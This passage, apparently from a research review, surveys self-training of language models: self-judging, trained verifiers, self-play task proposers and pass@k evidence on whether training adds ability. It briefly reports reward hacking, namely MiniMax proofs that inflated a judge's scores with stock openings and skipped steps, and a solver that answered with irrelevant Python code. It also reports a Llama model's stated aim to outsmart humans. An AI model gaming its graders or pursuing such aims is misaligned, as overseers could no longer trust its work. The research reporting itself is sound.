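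d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*k*(*U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ)

d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*k*(*U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ)

with α larger than β. Both quantities improve at a rate proportional to the gap between them, but the solver improves faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate of *k*(α − β). Since the solver's total improvement is always α/β times the judge's, the two meet at

*U*∞ = (α*U*ᵥ(0) − β*U*ₛ(0)) / (α − β)

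If the judge never improves, β is 0 and the solver ends up where the judge started. If the solver starts at 1.0, the judge starts at 0.8, and the judge improves a fifth as fast as the solver, they meet at 0.75, only a little beyond the judge's starting point.

Curves of this shape fit the training runs of several models well, but this is fairly weak support because almost any process with diminishing returns looks roughly exponential. Sun and colleagues borrowed the equations from the physics of potential energy rather than deriving them from how models learn. Their measure of uncertainty is also based on the probability a model gives to its own answers, so a model that becomes surer of a wrong answer counts as having improved. The formula also implies, oddly, that with the same judge, a solver that starts at 1.2 ends at 0.70, a better result than that of the solver that started at 1.0. The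 general idea that the judge limits the solver is more credible than the exact limit the formula predicts.

Sun and colleagues also studied adding a limited amount of outside data to the judging step. This raised the ceiling on improvement, and adding the data early or late in training made little difference.

### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, by a team mostly from Google, is a cleaner test of how much a judge can replace gold labels. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution,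 which a program can work out, and puzzles with more inhabitants are harder.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models, mainly the version with four billion weights (4B), on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. In the basic version of the loop:

1. The model answers each puzzle eight times.
2. The same model, prompted as a judge, gives 16 separate verdicts on each answer.
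3. The loop labels an answer good if at least 60% of the verdicts are "correct" and bad if at least 60% are "incorrect". With 16 verdicts, ten are enough either way. It discards the rest.
4. Training pairs a good answer with a bad answer to the same puzzle and makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one.

They tried three extensions. In the first, the judge explains what is wrong with an answer and the solver revises it. Training then uses the cases where the revision changes the verdict from "incorrect" to "correct". The second repeats the whole loop, and the third moves on to puzzles with four or five people after the first round. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the 4B model solved in a single attempt.

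| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Judge, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Judge, with revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Judge, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Judge, easy then medium puzzles | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Gold labels, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Gold labels, easy then medium puzzles | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

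The 53.3% took two stages of training with gold labels, so the fair comparison is with the judge's 44.8%. After a single round, accuracy was 46.6% with gold labels and 40.7% with the judge. In both cases, training with the judge produced about 62% of the improvement that gold labels did. The share was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where one round with the judge raised accuracy from 17.3% to 19.4% and one with gold labels raised it to 30.6%.

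More surprisingly, the 4B model also reached 53.3% when the judge labelled the easy puzzles and only the later, medium ones had gold labels, so replacing the gold labels on the easy puzzles did not lower its score. With gold labels for the easy puzzles and the judge's labels for the medium ones, it reached 48.0% at best.

This judge was poor at first, accepting 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones. By the formula for the gap, a filter with those error rates would raise accuracy on the easiest puzzles from 62% to only about 67%. Training raised it to 70.9%, perhaps because the model also learned from the rejected answers. After one round, the judge accepted 31 of the 50 right answers and only 9 of the 50 wrong ones, which may be why further rounds still helped. The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. The largest Gemma 3 model judged 68% of answers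 correctly with a prompt written for these puzzles and 90% with one of the general-purpose prompts.

With revision, the model with 12 billion weights went from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with gold labels. However, the gold-label run had only one round and no revision, so this doesn't show that the judge's labels were nearly as good as the true ones. The smallest model, with one billion weights, gained almost nothing from any version of the loop. Revision can also make a right answer wrong. In 100 cases with the model with 4 billion weights, one revision corrected 27 answers and spoiled 12.

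The researchers also measured the share of puzzles the 4B model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. This share, called pass@32, rose only from 78.0% to 78.8% after three rounds of training, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. The researchers conclude in their slides for *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* that the model may not have learned any new reasoning abilities. That fits the sharpening account of majority voting, but they give no pass@32 for the models they trained on gold labels, so it isn't clear whether gold labels would have raised it more.

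The gains were small on free-form questions, where no program supplied gold labels. Training the 4B model on 20,000 examples raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.8% to 77.4%.

### Picking out the right answer

A high pass@*k* is only useful if something can find the right answer among the *k*. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Jain had two more recent models attempt 86 AIME problems eight times each and then choose their own best answer. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer to 54.7% of the problems (47) but picked a right answer for only 41.9% (36). Jain calculates that this recovers 36% of the accuracy that perfect selection would have added. The figure for Gemini-3.5-flash was 43%. Majority voting didn't fix this, because the answers were too scattered.

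Jain also reports that the stronger of the two models lost more to bad selection, and concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend. This result can be consistent with the finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining computation, because the two measures are different. Song and colleagues measured how much a judge improves results compared with no selection, while Jain measured how far the judge falls short of perfect selection. Both can grow at once if the number of right answers to be found grows faster than the judge's ability to find them.

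Using a different model as the judge helped only if it was at least as capable as the solver. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge raised the share of right picks by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, that is three more right picks and two fewer, which would be weak evidence on its own. The result agrees with what Song and colleagues found when they swapped judges on thousands of problems.

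### Training the judge

None of these models had special training in judging their own mistakes. Several groups have since trained models to do this, or built more careful judging procedures, and got much better results. The groups differ in how much help they took from outside the model.

*MaxProof* (June 2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes how an earlier model, M2, learned to write proofs that a single judge scored using a marking scheme. The scores kept rising, so the company compared them with those of an independent grader. The share of proofs that the judge rated highly and the independent grader rated poorly had risen from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs had nearly tripled in length, and about 90% of them now opened with "We are given", up from 10%. Some skipped the hardest step with a phrase like "it can be shown".

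For the next model, M3, MiniMax decided that avoiding false acceptances mattered more than average accuracy. A program gives zero to malformed answers, and a model rewrites the rest in a standard format to reduce the effect of style. Three differently configured judges then grade each proof, and only the lowest score counts. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones, and their errors are independent. All three will accept 73% of the valid proofs but only 0.1% of the invalid ones. If just one proof in a hundred is valid, about 12% of the accepted proofs will be wrong, compared with 92% for a single judge. The improvement would be smaller if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

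M3's judges were mainly other companies' frontier models, and some used marking schemes based on human experts' solutions. MiniMax then trained M3 to find the errors that these judges had found. The finished model could write, grade and repair proofs by itself, and with a lot of computation per problem it exceeded the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. So a model can judge its own answers to very hard problems, but in this case it had learned to judge from other models and from people. *ProofVerifier* (2026) similarly used 20,900 training examples that came from agreement among several language models, with people auditing samples of the labels.

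Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a judge using reference solutions but no stronger model. A model that can't find the flaw in a proof can often find it by comparing the proof with a correct solution. They therefore ran the same model as a judge with and without the reference solution, and trained it to write the same criticism without the solution as it did with it. After training, the judge worked without reference solutions.

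They tested this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. The solver revised its answers for up to 20 rounds in response to the judge's comments. Accuracy reached 20.6% with the untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. The untrained judge gave higher scores from round to round, but accuracy stayed flat. On science questions that the solver had never answered correctly in preliminary testing, it scored 1.5% alone, 2.1% with the untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained one.

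A trained judge with four billion weights did almost as well as the one with eight billion, at 26.4%. This qualifies Jain's finding that a judge must be at least as capable as the solver. A smaller judge may be good enough if it has learned to find the kinds of mistakes the solver makes.

Wu and Raghunathan then used the judge's comments while training the solver. They started from a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy still rose to 29.8% when the comments came from the solver itself, which hadn't been trained as a judge, so most of the gain didn't depend on reference solutions. The comments gave the solver better attempts to learn from, but in both versions gold labels from outside the model determined which final answers were rewarded.

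*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) comes closest to a closed loop. Lee and Liang gave Qwen3 models questions without answers and had each model write up to eight solutions per question. The same model then checked whether each solution fitted the question, whether its facts were right, and whether it was correct overall. In the strictest setting, the model made each check five times, and they kept a solution only if it passed all 15. They then trained the model on the remaining solutions. If a good solution passes each check 95% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time, and the results are independent, 46% of the good solutions and 0.5% of the bad ones pass all 15.

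The four-billion-weight model's accuracy rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and by 6.7 points on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics is the sum of the two. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at programming, so the judging helped. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, improved less and less consistently.

People wrote the questions, and Lee and Liang used labelled test problems to choose which version of each trained model to keep. This helps to avoid a version that has started to get worse. Otherwise the training used no gold labels, tools or other models. The result is good evidence that a competent model can get more out of its own judgement than the early experiments suggested, at least in one pass, but it doesn't show whether more passes would keep helping.

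### When experts disagree

Mathematicians who have studied a proof usually agree on whether it is valid, but on many other questions experts disagree even after reading the same material. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on one such question: which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% for researchers who were strongly confident after discussion. The final test keeps 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues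 estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of these.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the 92 comparisons, and the other 18 models were within the range expected from guessing. With 19 models and so few comparisons, one might reach 60% by luck, although Fable 5 also improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting when it had more room to reason. Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, did no better than chance.

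A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that in *TASTE*, neither the researchers nor the models had a proper chance to think. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time, the researchers might agree more often, and the models might do better too. But the gold labels would still be opinions, because nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which ones produced something useful.

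A judge that is right 60% of the time could in principle still train a better proposal writer. If its errors were random, like the randomly reversed rewards that Wilson and colleagues tested, they would shrink the average update to a fifth of its proper size without changing its direction. But some of the models' errors have a common cause. The models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, although the researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered the same question. A loop with this judge would probably teach a model to answer the question more and more closely, whether or not the research was worth doing.

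## How the model sets its own problems

A model that keeps training on the same questions will eventually answer many of them correctly every time, and it may never solve some of the others. Either way, all its answers to a question then earn the same score, every advantage is zero, and the question no longer changes the weights. If the model solves a question with probability *p* and makes *n* attempts, the chance that they include both a success and a failure is

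1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this chance is 99% if *p* is 0.5, 34% if *p* is 0.95, and 8% if *p* is 0.99. The model therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of questions as it improves, even with a perfect checker. A proposer can supply new questions indefinitely, but it needs an incentive to make them neither too easy nor too hard.

### Rewarding the right difficulty

Zhao and colleagues base the proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

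*r* = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use votes, so they replace the success rate with *p*, the share of the solver's answers that match the most frequent one:

*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

The table compares the two rewards, along with the chance that eight attempts would give mixed results.

| Rate (*s* or *p*) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
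| Absolute Zero's reward | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| R-Zero's reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance of mixed results | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula appears to favour tasks that are almost impossible, since a task with one success in a hundred attempts would earn 0.99. But if the solver makes only eight attempts at such a task, it will usually fail all of them, and the proposer will get nothing. For a task with a true success rate of *p*, the average reward over eight attempts is

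(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

which is highest, at about 0.65, when *p* is about one quarter. So Absolute Zero does favour harder tasks than R-Zero, but not extremely hard ones.

Huang and colleagues justify aiming for one half with a theorem about how far the solver is from the best it could do on a question. This distance is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. The expression is largest when *p* is one half, but it is only a lower bound, so the solver might still learn more from a harder question.

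The theorem also treats *p* as a success rate, whereas R-Zero measures agreement among the solver's answers. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, *p* is 1 and the question counts as too easy. *p* can never be 0, because the most frequent answer always has at least one vote.

### Three kinds of task from one program

In Absolute Zero, each task starts as a triple of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. Suppose the program adds the squares of the odd numbers below some limit, the input is 12 and the output is 286. The loop makes three kinds of task by withholding one part of the triple:

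- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input, and has to work out the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it has to write the program. The proposer takes a program from memory and writes several new inputs, say 4, 6, 8 and 10, with a short description. The interpreter returns 10, 35, 84 and 165. The solver gets the description and half of the pairs, and its program must also give the right outputs for the other half. A program that only memorised the outputs for 4 and 6 would fail on 8.

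Before a proposal becomes a task, the interpreter checks that the program runs and returns something, that it uses no packages from a list of those that could interfere with the computer, and that it gives the same output twice. The last check excludes programs that use random numbers, because they have no single right output. Every valid triple goes into memory, regardless of its reward.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one triple, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model used it to write an initial stock of triples before training. The update compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, not only with other attempts at the same question. So a task that the solver always gets right can still affect the weights, though it doesn't help distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

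The table gives average scores in percent before and after training. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages, and the training included no problems from these benchmarks.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
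| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the three Qwen sizes. The trend comes entirely from mathematics, since the gains in coding were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points. Surprisingly, practice with Python programs helped much more in mathematics than in coding. This may be partly because the starting scores in mathematics understate what the models could do. The 14B model started below the 7B one, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 37.0% in mathematics, only about two points less than the 7B coder model after self-play.

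The 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best overall score of any 7B model trained in a similar way on human-written problems. In mathematics alone, some models trained on human-written problems did better, scoring up to 45.8%.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. The full method raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8% to 46.8%. Training on deduction tasks alone raised it to 43.3%, and training without induction tasks raised it to 43.8%. It also reached 43.8% when the proposer wasn't shown past triples. When the proposer was prompted but not trained, the model reached 45.4%, so about four fifths of the gain didn't require the difficulty reward.

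A Llama model trained this way sometimes produced alarming reasoning, including a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that a loop without human-written tasks still needs human oversight.

### Proposers without an interpreter

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately. In each round:

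1. The proposer writes competition-style mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The proposer gets the reward for agreement near one half, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
2. After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those on which the most frequent answer has three to seven votes out of ten.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 updates, with the vote in place of a gold label.

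According to the project page for *R-Zero*, three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.1% and of the 8B version from 49.2% to 54.7%. Training the proposer helped more in *R-Zero* than in Absolute Zero. The 4B model reached 44.4% with an untrained proposer and 48.1% after the first round with a trained one. The difference was smaller for the 8B model, which reached 51.9% and 53.4%.

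*Self-Questioning Language Models* uses a simpler reward. The proposer gets 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers match, and 0 otherwise. For programming, where checking is easier than solving, the proposer writes five tests with each problem and gets 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. The same model is used as proposer and solver. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and its coding version improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on competition programming.

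These gains should be discounted somewhat. Rewarding the solver only for formatting its answer correctly raised the score on linear equations to 55.3%, about 70% of the improvement, though it explained much less of the gain in multiplication. The scores are also each run's best over 100 updates, as measured on the test questions. Scores were somewhat lower with a proposer that never trained than with one updated every five steps, at 93.4%, 56.3% and 34.3% on the three tasks.

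Open-ended requests have no short answer to vote on, so in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a separate reward model to score the replies. They reward the proposer for requests whose replies get low average scores. The training uses no human-written requests, but the reward model had already been trained on data about which replies people prefer. In some runs, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, even when this clearly didn't help.

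Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score to both players' rewards. The starting model checks each request and reply against seven criteria, such as whether the request is clear and whether the reply is well organised. With this addition, they report, training could continue more or less indefinitely. GPT-4o compared the trained model's replies with those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and preferred the trained model's in 40.6% of cases. Two identical models would each win about a third of the comparisons and tie the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a set of requests generated by an older OpenAI model, gave 40.9%. Self-play after ordinary training raised the figure to 43.1%, although results on typical chatbot requests got worse. The conference abstract for *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports improvements in mathematics and coding.

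One example request is for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver replies that this is probably impossible but offers a design based on the claim that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times that at sea level. The true figure is about 11 times. None of the seven criteria concerns factual accuracy, so only the reward model could have penalised the mistake.

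### Harder problems, worse labels

R-Zero rewards its proposer most for questions that split the solver's answers evenly, but the solver's majority vote is also less likely to be right on those questions. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The vote was right on 79% of the questions from the first round, 69% from the second and 63% from the third. The questions also became harder, as the first round's solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third's.

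A separate check against answers from Google's Gemini found that the votes were less accurate, falling from 71% after one round to 49% after three and 42% after four. The exact accuracy is uncertain, but it fell every round in both checks. The votes were even less accurate when one model both wrote and answered the questions, as in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. They were right on 63% of questions in the first round and 33% in the third, and the model's performance peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

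Absolute Zero also uses one model to set and solve problems, but its labels don't get worse as the problems get harder, because the interpreter runs hard programs as reliably as easy ones.

Some human-labelled data may help where there is no interpreter. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts a model on a small labelled set, then has it add its own labels over several rounds, gradually moving to harder questions. Label accuracy stayed fairly stable as difficulty increased, but dropped steeply for a model that didn't train in rounds.

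### How proposers fail

Proposers sometimes write trivial problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues note that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to produce programs that do little more than return their input. Such a program earns a reward of 0 because the solver always gets it right, but a program that fails the interpreter's checks earns −1. A proposer that often makes mistakes in complicated programs may therefore do better with trivial ones. The trivial programs also go into memory, where they serve as examples for later proposals.

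Repetition is hard to prevent. Without the penalty for similar questions, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.1% to 45.8%. However, *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that this penalty only compares questions within a batch, so the proposer can return to questions that earned high rewards in earlier rounds. The penalty also measures overlap in wording, so it can miss questions that take the same reasoning. For example, it would treat adding the squares of the odd numbers below 12 as a different question from finding the total area of square tiles whose side lengths are those numbers.

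Asking for variety doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-Questioning Language Models* had the model write 6,400 arithmetic questions in advance, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These questions were less varied than those from a proposer trained alongside the solver, and the solver learned less from them.

Ill-posed questions can earn high rewards when the rewards are based on votes. If a question asks how many whole numbers there are between 1 and 10, half the answers might be 8 and half 10, depending on whether the solver counts the ends. R-Zero's formula gives its highest reward to an even split like this. R-Zero also filters out questions whose answers agree very little, which are often ambiguous, but this question would pass. Removing the filter lowered the mathematics average by 1.7 points and the general reasoning average by 4.5.

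*Self-Questioning Language Models* presents the question 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which the proposer wrote after 20 updates, to show that the problems become harder but not too hard. The solver rounds the result of the division down from 3.69 to 3 and answers 235. The correct answer is about 235.69, but if most attempts round the same way, the vote will reward 235.

R-Zero's scores also peak early and then decline. In Huang and colleagues' runs, a model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round and the 4B model after three. Wang, Li and colleagues ran the loop for 15 rounds and found that scores peaked at round 4. Worsening labels can't fully explain the decline, because the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety from training on self-generated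 data, a form of model collapse, may matter more.

The decline isn't inevitable. *J-Zero* reports steady improvement through ten rounds, the longest run tested, while R-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same tests. J-Zero's proposer gets a higher reward for tasks on which a judge gives the solver's replies low scores. That could encourage impossible tasks, but the solver trains only on tasks where its replies' scores vary most. This would usually exclude impossible tasks, since all the replies to them would score low.

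The researchers also keep training the judge, using pairs of replies whose ranking they assume in advance. They assume that the solver's reply is better than the proposer's, since the proposer isn't trained to answer, and that a reply assembled from answers to easier subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. They checked both assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. Excluding ties, its rankings matched the first assumption 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. They matched the second 21% of the time in the first round and 70 to 80% later, once the solver could handle the subtasks reliably.

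With a fixed judge, J-Zero stopped improving after about three rounds. Its final score was 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones than when the judge kept training. On checkable tasks, the fixed-judge version still beat R-Zero by 3.1 points, so most of J-Zero's advantage there didn't come from continuing to train the judge. Both versions started with a reward model already trained to judge replies, which R-Zero doesn't have. J-Zero shows that a loop starting with such a model can keep improving for ten rounds without new outside data.

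### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a self-play loop keeps improving only if the amount of learnable structure in its data, which they measure with epiplexity, grows from round to round. They think difficulty is the wrong target. If a proposer wrote multiplication problems with longer and longer numbers, the solver would fail more often but would have nothing new to learn beyond carrying out the same method more carefully.

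They ran two small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. In the first, various models wrote tasks and others trained on them. Stronger proposers produced tasks with more learnable structure, and induction tasks had much more of it than the other two kinds. This fits the drop in scores when Zhao and colleagues removed induction. In the second, they followed the loop over repeated rounds. The estimate fluctuated sharply and showed no steady growth, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems narrowed to a few patterns.

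Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Role asymmetry.** Writing and checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can train a solver that is better than its own proposer and verifier. The solver's improvement then has to carry over to the other two roles, for example by turning its best solutions back into new problems.
- **Larger capacity.** The model should gain weights, or room for longer reasoning, as the data become richer. With a fixed limit on reasoning, the solver may fail simply because it runs out of space.
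- **Outside information.** The proposer should look for documents related to the solver's failures and write tasks about them, such as finding a contradiction between two texts. This means that the loop is no longer closed.

They didn't test these remedies, and the evidence for them is mixed. J-Zero's results support the idea that the other roles must keep up with the solver. Larger models peaked later in R-Zero, which is some evidence that capacity helps. But in Liu, Qi and colleagues' experiment, the estimated structure rose with solver size up to a point and then fell, which they attribute to large models memorising the data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) does use outside information, giving its proposer up to five example questions from outside the loop to keep the questions it writes from drifting. J-Zero kept going for ten rounds without anything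 similar, so outside information may become necessary only in longer runs.

Liu, Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have not yet widely validated epiplexity, and that learnable structure isn't always useful for the task. The estimate could therefore grow while the model gets better at something that isn't useful.

### Difficulty and importance

Suppose a solver succeeds half the time at proving a lemma that dozens of other proofs could use, and half the time at adding up a list of 40 numbers. Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer a reward of 0.5 for either task, because it uses only the solver's success rate. It leaves out what else a theorem would help to prove or explain, which is what the theorem's value depends on.

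*Self-Questioning Language Models* has no safeguard against irrelevant or uninteresting questions, and suggests that a language model could score them. Such scoring would bring back the problem of unreliable judges, which *TASTE* illustrated with research proposals.

Theorem provers can avoid some of this difficulty by tying new conjectures to unsolved targets, as Bailey and colleagues did. But people chose those targets, so people still decided what was worth proving. A system could instead measure a result's worth by counting how often later proofs use it, which requires no human opinion. If the system also writes the later theorems, however, it could raise the count by inventing many that depend on the result but are no more important than it is.

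## Whether self-training adds ability or only makes it more reliable

A model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts is more useful than one that solves it in 5%. But the second model can already solve the problem, since 50 attempts would include at least one right answer 92% of the time. If self-training only makes occasional successes reliable, it will stop helping once the model reliably solves everything it used to solve now and then. If it also lets the model solve new problems, it could keep helping for much longer.

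### Pass@k before and after training

Researchers try to separate the two effects by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and a benchmark's pass@*k* is the average over its problems. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and use the estimate

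pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model makes four attempts, one is right, and *k* is 2. Three of the six possible pairs leave out the right attempt, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting *p* = 0.25 into the first formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut is too low on average.

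Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves each 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 60% but lowers it on the second to zero, perhaps because the method that works on the first has displaced the one the second needs.

| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 81% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

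The trained model is six times as accurate on a single attempt, but the untrained model has the higher average with 14 or more attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. The table tracks Qwen2.5-7B through one training run on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 kept for testing.

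| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The untrained model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

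With so many attempts, some right answers could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model sometimes got right without showing any working, and the untrained model still overtook the trained one. They also read the untrained model's working on the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Results were similar in programming, where guessing is less likely to succeed because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

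Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't take a model beyond what it could already do. They suggest that there are so many possible texts that a model can find right answers only by staying close to what it learned in pretraining, so it rarely comes across a new method. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat the untrained model, however many attempts each was given.

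Ordinary training also has little direct effect on pass@256. As *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out, a problem that the model solves in one of eight training attempts is already almost certain to be solved in 256. Only problems with no successes leave room for improvement, and those give no training signal. Even some of those leave little room, because a model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, although its pass@256 is almost exactly 1. A higher pass@256 therefore has to come mostly from practice on other problems.

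Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the same test on self-play. They compared three- and seven-billion-weight models trained with Absolute Zero to the models they started from, allowing up to 512 attempts at each programming problem and 2,048 at each AIME problem. Self-play improved results with few attempts. The starting models did better with many, but that difference was not statistically significant. So self-play may do less damage than ordinary reinforcement learning, possibly because the proposer keeps supplying varied tasks. It didn't increase the number of problems the models could solve given many attempts, which matches the knights-and-knaves experiment, where pass@32 barely moved.

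Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't go beyond the starting model in principle, because training can't raise a solution's probability from zero. This is true but rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so any proof short enough to write down has some chance of appearing. In practice, self-play is limited by how often a solution appears in a feasible number of attempts, and training can change that.

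### A few different decisions

If training only made a model more confident in what it already preferred, sampling the untrained model in a way that strongly favours its likely responses should give the same improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used a sampling method that aims to draw responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the sampling method gave no consistent gain there.

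They then had the untrained model write the answers, but replaced its preferred token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on AIME to 18.4%, achieving nine tenths of the gain from training. Part of the effect came from the first word. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. The later substitutions contributed more, and inserting words like "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't have the same effect.

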